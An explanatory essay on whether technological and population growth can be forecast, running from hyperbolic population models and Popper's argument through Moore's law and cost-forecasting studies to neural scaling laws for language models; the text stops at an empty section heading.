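- People have more children when they can feed them, so the population grows until income falls back to what people need to survive. The size of the population therefore depends on the level of technology.
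- Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves faster when there are more people.
- A larger population produces faster technical progress, which allows faster population growth, which produces a still larger population.

If doubling the number of people doubles the rate at which technology improves, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the population follows the hyperbola.

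Many mechanisms could produce the same curve, so Kremer looked for evidence elsewhere. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could hold the most people should have advanced furthest. They had by about 1500, when Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This is better evidence than another fit to the population curve, but it compares only a few cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

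Yakovenko describes a similar loop with two quantities, population and a broad measure of knowledge and technology, each of which speeds up the growth of the other. The growth rate then works out as a constant plus an amount proportional to the population:

growth rate = 1/*T* + *N*/*C*

When the population is small, the constant matters most and growth is exponential. Later the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. This explains why the earliest growth was steady, which the 1960 formula could not. But to match the record after 1700, Yakovenko has to cut *C* to about a quarter of its earlier value. With the old constants, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today. The loop alone does not explain the Industrial Revolution, and he attributes the change to fossil fuels. Atmospheric carbon dioxide did rise in proportion to the population from 1700 to 2000, but coal supplied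 only a small share of the world's energy in 1700, so fuel probably did not start the acceleration.

In Norton's terms, the extrapolation was licensed by the fact that extra output led to extra people. Kremer's model allowed for this to end, because it has population growth slowing once incomes are high enough. Defenders of fixed laws can therefore say, as Popper would have, that the hyperbola was a trend that ended when the condition it depended on no longer held. Defenders of an open future can reply that nobody in 1960 knew when couples across the world would choose smaller families. Even now, fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to the demographer Peter McDonald in IBTimes UK.

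### Researchers who are not people

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to the value of everything the world produces. He added random shocks, so his model gave a range of possible futures instead of one curve. When he fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047.

Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, just as von Foerster had not expected the population to. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. In a version of his model where production uses up natural resources, growth could end in collapse. Growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. Another weakness is that nobody measured ancient output. Economists estimate it largely by multiplying the population by a guess at income per person, so for most of history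 his data add little to the population estimates.

The American blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the break in the population curve explains why economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960. For most of history, more wealth meant more food, more people and more inventors. Modern economies instead turn extra wealth into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything. AI could let people turn wealth into researchers again. Alexander thought this might work even if the AI systems were not much smarter than humans, as long as a richer world could run more of them. He called the argument very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

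The argument identifies the right link, but restoring it may not be enough to make growth speed up again. Suppose that better technology doubles the world's output and that the larger budget pays for twice as many AI researchers. If improving technology by a further 1% now takes less than twice as much research as before, growth speeds up and the equation of 1960 applies again. If it takes exactly twice as much, growth stays at the same rate, and if it takes more, growth slows down. The population curve doesn't show which of these will happen, because it records what human inventors achieved while many easy discoveries remained.

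Alexander accepts that some other bottleneck would eventually stop such growth. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues go further and are optimistic that AI will avoid a singularity because the human population did. Neither can grow to infinity, but the comparison gives little indication of when AI growth would slow. Human population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, which doesn't apply to AI. Something else would have to limit AI growth, such as the supply of chips and electricity, the difficulty of the remaining problems, or a decision by people to stop building more systems.

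## Moore's law and the growth of knowledge

Von Foerster and his students expected technology to keep pace with population growth for at least three more generations. That was a forecast about inventions nobody had made yet. Three years earlier, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had argued that no forecast of this kind can be scientific. The core of his argument is short:

- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
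- Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept the first premise. He defended the second by saying that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. In a later book, *The Open Universe*, he tried to prove that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results in advance. Masrani notes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that Popper credited the technique to Turing, who had described it to him in about 1950.

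Popper ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. He still allowed economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but this does not prove that there will be any. Similarly, a professor cannot prove that a class will miss some exam questions by saying that nobody knows the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The article accepts that people will probably keep making unexpected discoveries. That is hard to doubt, but it is an extrapolation from past discoveries, and Popper claimed to have a purely logical argument.

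People can also know the outline of a future invention without knowing its details. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a television set.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper distinguished scientific predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies, which have the form "Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that astronomers can prophesy eclipses, but only because the Solar System is isolated, stationary and repetitive, whereas human society is none of these.

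Deutsch, who takes much of his philosophy from Popper, puts more weight on explanation. In *Against Bayesianism*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him whether legitimate predictions differ from prophecies by relying on good explanations, and he answered "Exactly." Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain.

He gives the example of someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Learning about nuclear power by magic might have made the forecast worse, because the forecaster could have concluded that people would soon burn far less coal and oil and that the atmosphere would not warm. The forecaster would not have anticipated the environmental movement that opposed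 nuclear plants.

Even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody decides to move the planet. Deutsch still considers astronomers' forecasts of the orbit legitimate, because we can explain why moving Mars would take an extreme change in what humans can do. He also accepts calculations of the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth. But he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the next hundred years carry a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or its long-term prospects. Ord attributes more than half of that risk to AI.

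Masrani uses the same distinction against forecasts of superintelligence. His essay criticizes longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. He thinks longtermists believe in a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", according to which the language model GPT-3 had to be a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. He compares this to predicting that a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will be fifty feet tall at fifty.

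Masrani was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had raised several objections to Popper's argument. Daniel pointed out that social and economic development is also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that planning for it is pointless. He argued that forecasting AI differs only in degree from forecasting the climate of 2100. He added that people have to weigh uncertain dangers against better-understood ones, because a good forecast of warming by 2100 is of little use if an AI system kills everyone in 2050. Masrani replied that climatologists rely on laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, whereas AI forecasters have only trends.

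Masrani is right that physics supports climate forecasts in a way that it does not support dates for superintelligence. But climate forecasts also depend on how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends partly on technology that does not exist yet, so climatologists make a separate forecast for each of several possible emissions paths. One of Daniel's examples is conditional in the same way. It says that if Moore's law continued, people could buy as much computing power as a brain has for a certain price by a certain year. A follower of Popper can accept that forecast and object only when somebody predicts the same result without the condition.

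Masrani goes too far when he calls it "completely nonsensical" to predict artificial general intelligence within fifty years. If nobody can know what people will discover, nobody can rule out that they will discover how to build it in that time.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law is a hard case for Popper because this technology forecast stayed roughly right for half a century. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the chip industry. For each year, he plotted the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. He had five points, from a single transistor in 1959 to about 64 components in 1965. The number had doubled roughly every year, so he extended the line to 1975 and predicted 65,000 components.

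Moore's line could not extend far back in time, since it gives half a component for 1958. But he argued that it could extend forwards to 65,000 components, because engineers could get there by improving the optical methods they already used, without any fundamental research. The most complex chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of that number.

That year Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, looked again at where the growth had come from. Manufacturers had made chips larger, they had made components smaller, and designers had found cleverer layouts that wasted less space. He thought they had almost run out of space to save, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. (The often-quoted figure of 18 months refers to computing performance and came from a colleague at Intel.)

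The table starts from Intel's first microprocessor and doubles its number of transistors every two years.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million |
| 2006 | Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 426 million |
| 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell | 208 billion | 218 billion |

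If the number had doubled every year, as it did before 1965, a chip in 2024 would have had about 20 billion billion transistors.

The agreement in the last row makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was. Blackwell is two large pieces of silicon joined together, with more than a hundred times the area of the 4004. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years, so whether the trend held depends on whether we count transistors per chip or per unit of area.

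Keeping the doubling going required inventions that Moore could not have described in 1965. Since about 2011, manufacturers have built transistors as upright fins instead of flat layers, because very small flat ones leaked too much current. They now print the finest patterns with a machine that fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which air and glass absorb, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

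### Knowing the pace without the content

Popper's second premise relies on a contradiction, since anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. But someone can know how fast discoveries will improve a product without contradiction. An engineer in 1975 could expect chips with a million transistors around 1990 without knowing how to make one. Like the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, the transistor count reflects many improvements together without showing what they were. So Popper's logical argument does not rule out forecasts of how fast technology will improve, and we have to judge them by their record and the reasons behind them.

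*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, an online discussion of one of Deutsch's talks, makes a similar point with chess. A spectator would have to play at least as well as a strong chess program to predict its every move, but a weak player can still be confident that the program will win. The discussion also asks how Deutsch can know that a forecasting method is biased in a particular direction if the future is unknowable.

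The chess example shows that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps towards it, but it is less helpful for judging Moore's law. The program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and no chess program can win from a hopeless position. Nobody in 1975 knew whether physics allowed another fifty years of improvements, or whether engineers would find them in time.

A follower of Popper can also reply that a forecast of pace succeeds only by luck if it doesn't explain the pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Popper's view that a trend needs explaining. Someone who extended the line on Moore's graph only because it was straight could not have known whether it would bend in 1980 or 2020.

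Moore did better than that, because he based his 1975 revision on an account of what had caused the growth. But his account covered only the next few years. For the decades afterwards, the most anyone could say was that no known law of physics prevented much smaller transistors. Deutsch makes the same kind of argument about ageing. When Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books that appeared to predict human immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch answered that a fixed date would be a prophecy and that he should not have given one, but that nothing in current biology suggests a law limiting the human lifespan. Such an argument can show that something may be possible, but it gives no reason to expect it in any particular year, so it can't support the dated predictions that Moore's law makes.

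### Eighteen times the research

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) supplied much of the missing explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling every two years means growing at a steady 35% a year. If a constant number of researchers had sustained that growth, their productivity would have been constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that it took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' total spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

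By this measure, research productivity fell by almost 7% a year, halving about every ten years. With the research effort of 1971, the industry of 2014 would have improved its chips by only 2% a year and taken about 36 years to reach the next doubling. The steady growth on Moore's graph therefore depended on a steep rise in research spending, which the graph did not show. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

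Companies could afford this because they kept finding new buyers for better chips, from businesses that wanted computers to people who wanted phones. They also used Moore's law as a target. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that told chip designers and equipment makers what each would need to have ready, and by when. A company that fell behind expected to lose customers to one that kept up. Because companies adjusted their spending to meet the schedule, the forecast helped to make itself true, and growth stayed steady even as the work became much harder.

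The explanation counters the claim that the forecast succeeded by luck, though mostly in hindsight. It also shows that the trend depended on physical room to make transistors smaller and on customers willing to pay for ever more research. In 1975 nobody could have known that customers would keep paying, because that depended on products nobody had invented yet, such as the smartphone.

These figures also bear on whether AI researchers could accelerate growth, a question the population curve left open. Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. But faster computers do not automatically provide more factories, machines or experiments, which make up much of the cost of chip research. The 14% is also an average over 43 years and would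 rise sharply if engineers ran out of ways to shrink transistors.

### Chips in 2026

Parts of the original pattern have ended. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could switch faster without overheating the chip. Then leaking current made this impossible, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Moore's first graph was about cost, and by some industry estimates the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s.

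Transistors are still getting smaller, but more slowly. TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, began large-scale production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020 and its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. (These are marketing names and no longer give the size of a transistor.) By TSMC's own figures, a typical mixture of circuits is about one and a half times as dense in the newer generation. Doubling every two years would have made it more than six times as dense.

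Chipmakers in 2026 partly compensate for the slowdown by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, and by designing chips for particular tasks such as running neural networks. Computers can therefore keep improving quickly even though the pattern Moore described has weakened. Atoms have a definite size, so the shrinking had to end eventually, as defenders of fixed laws can point out. But engineers repeatedly predicted its end too early because they did not know what their successors would invent, and defenders of an open future can cite those failed predictions.

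### Fifty-three technologies

Moore's law may also look impressive only because people remember the forecasts that worked. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this by collecting cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in the records, they then forecast later costs using only the data up to that year.

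They used a model called a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a product's cost, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and is negative when costs fall. The last term, *n*ₜ, is a random shock with a typical size of *K*. For transistors, *μ* is about −0.50, so the cost fell by around 40% a year. For milk, *μ* is −0.02.

The choice of model affects the forecast after an unusual year. Someone who fits a straight line through all the points expects the cost to return to that line, whereas in a random walk the shock is permanent and the next forecast starts from the current cost. To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add *τ* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years.

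Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up, which adds *τ* to the expected squared error, measured in units of *K*². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from limited data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. This adds *τ*²/*m*. The typical error is therefore

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table gives this error as a multiple of *K*.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | Unlimited data |
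|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

More data helps most with long forecasts, but it cannot remove the error from future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five past changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. They corrected for this by assuming that shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. The carry-over they needed was stronger than the average they found in the individual records, and they admit they cannot say whether the model is correct in detail. Using up to 16 past changes improved the forecasts by roughly the expected amount. This suggests the trends were fairly stable, since old data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates of progress had kept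 changing.

They apply the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 past changes, they estimate a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. For 2030, which is 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

0.82 × *e*^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt

With the correction for shocks that carry over, the formula gives a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.18 per watt for the price of panels in 2030. It also gives a 5% chance that they will cost more than they did in 2013. Even a range this wide would be very useful to a company choosing between solar power and a fuel with steady prices. By late 2024, the wholesale price of Chinese panels had fallen to about $0.10 per watt, or $0.07 in 2013 money. That was far below the middle forecast of $0.27 for that year but inside the 95% range, whose lower end was about $0.06.

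This is a good answer to the claim that forecasts of pace succeed only by luck. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how engineers had improved the products, yet they estimated fairly accurately how large their forecast errors would be. They also included sudden changes in trend, and found these were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

The test is weaker than its 6,391 forecasts suggest. Many of the forecasts overlap, and 39 of the 53 products are chemicals or metals. Farmer and Lafond also chose the products by looking at the whole record, which no forecaster could have done at the time. For example, they left out nuclear electricity because its cost had risen, although experts had predicted for decades that it would be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results do not depend much on which data they include. Still,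 they tested whether costs that fell over a whole period fell steadily within it. A forecaster looking at a new technology first has to guess whether its cost will keep falling at all.

An explanation should help with that guess, and the best-known candidate is Wright's law. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Manufacturers presumably learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts that simply extend the trend over time, and finds that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

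The reason is probably algebraic. If cost is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), as in Wright's law, where *x* is total production, and production grows as *e*^(*gt*), then cost falls as *e*^(−*bgt*), the same steady decline as in Moore's law. The two formulas disagree only when the growth rate of production changes. If a government suddenly bought ten times as many solar panels, Wright's law would predict an extra fall in their cost, but Moore's law would not.

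## Neural scaling laws

Forecasters can use Wright's law to predict when a cost will fall only if they also have a forecast of production. Researchers who train language models use similar fitted formulas, called scaling laws, which relate a neural network's error to its size, its data or its computing power.

The error in these formulas is usually the training loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it gave the token that came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, the same score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. The training loss is the average over many tokens, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. A model that gave every correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30. The average doesn't show which tokens the model predicted poorly, so it is a coarse-grained description of what the model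 has learned.

### A law and its corrections

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For computing power the formula was

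*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸/*C*)^0.050

where *C* is in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day). The pattern held while *C* grew about a hundred-million-fold. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. The arrangement of the weights hardly mattered, and Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which holds almost regardless of what the gas is made of.

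They also knew that the formulas had to fail. A power law falls towards zero, but no model can predict text perfectly, because writers often could have chosen another word. The formulas also contradicted each other. Their recipe for using more compute added text so slowly that the loss would eventually drop below what their own data formula allowed for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that the numbers could be ten times too high or too low. The point was closer than the many orders of magnitude they described, because GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, needed about 3,600 petaflop-days, going by the figure in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

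The recipe itself turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted this formula:

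*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The table applies them to two DeepMind models that took roughly the same computing power to train.

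| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| *A*/*N*^*α* | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| *B*/*D*^*β* | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. Most of the avoidable loss in the earlier model Gopher came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to check this diagnosis, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla, to reach only 63.4%.

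Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had handled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower the rate gradually over a run, and the model improves considerably as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and used the loss partway through long runs to estimate what shorter runs would achieve. The rate was still high at those points, so training small models on moderate amounts of text looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' models, and they left the weights that represent the vocabulary out of their count of model size. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement to this omission combined with the models' small size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024)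 estimates that correcting the advice was worth as much as 1.75 times the computing power for models the size of GPT-2, and four times for models the size of Google's PaLM.

The 2022 formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by measuring the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their fit was

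*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. They also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The new constants change Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but they matter more for larger models. The estimated room for improvement between Chinchilla and an ideal predictor shrinks by over a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. The old constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight. The new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used and the paper's two other methods supported.

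Researchers are still changing the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. In one test, the combined formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, but it hardly improved the forecasts furthest from the fitted data. In another test, it cut the error of the furthest forecasts by more than four fifths.

### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known success of scaling laws is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a power law with a floor to smaller runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and the result fell almost exactly on the curve.

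The extrapolation to GPT-4 was less daring than a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power suggests, because under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent that increase lowers the loss by only 37%. Still, the forecast's error was far smaller than 37%, and OpenAI needed that accuracy because it could afford to train GPT-4 only once. The extrapolation worked because the small models had the same design and the same kind of training as the large one. Outsiders cannot repeat it, because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it.

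OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve programming problems. It extrapolated the pass rate on a test called HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another task, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

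### Jumps in ability

Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this problem, pointing out that an economy can grow smoothly while the technologies behind it change completely, and that a smoothly falling loss might hide big changes in what models can do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By their account, nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

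In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its score is that chance multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
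|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model can improve steadily while its score on an all-or-nothing measure stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, but that they allowed that some jumps might be real. The paper also reports sudden changes in small models, even though it used continuous measurements of their internal workings.

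*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, rejects Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different scoring method. It also objects that they made emergence look rare by counting a task as emergent only if it passed a very demanding threshold. A more practical objection is that the jump in performance is real for someone who asks a model for a sum, whatever causes it, because an answer with nine correct digits out of ten is not much use.

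Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps forecasters somewhat, because when a score jumps suddenly, they can still extrapolate the smoothly changing quantity beneath it. OpenAI did something like this with HumanEval by working with the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes measurably while the rate itself is still tiny. But the method only works if small models succeed at least occasionally, which is why OpenAI excluded the hardest problems. Someone must also have thought of the ability beforehand and written a test for it.

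Even on a given test, performance won't necessarily follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether performance followed a simple formula in the training loss, and found a close fit for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, varied too erratically to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

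Details of the experiment could also change the result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. For one task, switching that text from web pages to computer code reversed which training collection appeared better. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

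The 39% is not a general estimate of how often abilities are predictable. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects, and they think better measurement may remove some of the irregularities. One task seemed to have no trend only because the models in one study were too similar to reveal one. Tasks on which performance suddenly improves may also follow an S-shaped curve, which is predictable once enough of it is visible. Even so, the result seriously undermines the practice of treating a forecast of loss as a forecast of ability, because the link between them has to be checked task by task.

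### Reinforcement learning

Predicting text is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Developers therefore measure progress by the share of problems the model solves, which cannot exceed 100%.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a power law fitted this progress less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

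pass rate = *S* + (*M* − *S*)/(1 + (*H*/*C*)^*k*)

*S* is the pass rate at the start and *M* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *H* is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and *k* sets how steeply it improves.

Researchers rarely train models for long enough to see the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits only the part of the curve before it flattens, because the runs were too short to determine *M* with any confidence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of percentage points, and both fit the data almost perfectly.

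To see how this can happen, suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *k* is 1. The second row of the table follows the S-shaped curve, and the third follows its tangent at *H*, with computing power on a logarithmic scale.

| Computing power | *H*/2 | *H* | 2*H* | 10*H* | 100*H* | 1,000*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ceiling | 33% | 40% | 47% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Without a ceiling | 33% | 40% | 47% | 63% | 86% | 109% |

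Someone with data from *H*/2 to 2*H* could not tell which formula was right. The formula without a ceiling must fail eventually, since no model can solve 109% of the problems, but the early data do not show when. Wiser and colleagues could decide between two similar formulas for bacterial fitness only because they had data from another 30,000 generations.

In the 2026 comparison, extrapolations were very reliable up to about twice the computing power for mathematics, and less so for coding and planning. That is far less than the factor of ten thousand for GPT-4's loss. The ceiling also applies to a particular model and training method, so a curve that levels off does not show that AI systems in general have stopped improving. A developer can start from a better model or change the method, and the old curve gives little indication of how much that would help.

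### Explaining the curves

A forecaster would have more reason to trust a scaling law if someone could explain it. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than they seem to. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most differences between such photographs come from a small number of factors, such as the person, the angle and the light. With *d* factors, the photographs lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images.

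On this theory, learning resembles mapping a landscape from a limited number of measured heights. Halving the distance between measurements takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a flat map and 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions. More text gives the model more points, and more weights let it divide the landscape into smaller pieces. If the landscape is smooth, the error falls by a fixed factor each time the spacing halves, so it follows a power law. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived an exponent of about 4/*d*.

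Bahri and colleagues tested this by having one network generate artificial data with a known *d* and training other networks on it. The exponents were close to 4/*d*. The match was much less clear for ordinary image datasets. In other experiments, merging the categories the network had to recognise left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the data than on the task.

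Applying the theory to language is harder. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights would mean that text varies in about 53 ways, while Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 would mean about 12. The two teams used different text, but much of the disagreement comes from their formulas, because only the later one includes a minimum loss that remains however large the model gets. Since the theory can accommodate either exponent, it doesn't help much in choosing between the fits.

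The 2024 re-fit gives the theory some support. In the simple models that Bahri and colleagues could solve exactly, the exponents for weights and data are equal. The exponents published in 2022 were 0.34 and 0.28, but the re-fitted ones are 0.348 and 0.366, which are equal within their margins of error. Equal exponents also explain the rule of 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to weights changes with the budget *C* as *C*^((*α* − *β*)/(*α* + *β*)), so it stays the same if the exponents are equal.

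The theory still assumes a smooth landscape, which text may not have, since changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that the reason cross-entropy loss follows a power law "remains unclear".

### Where the curve should bend

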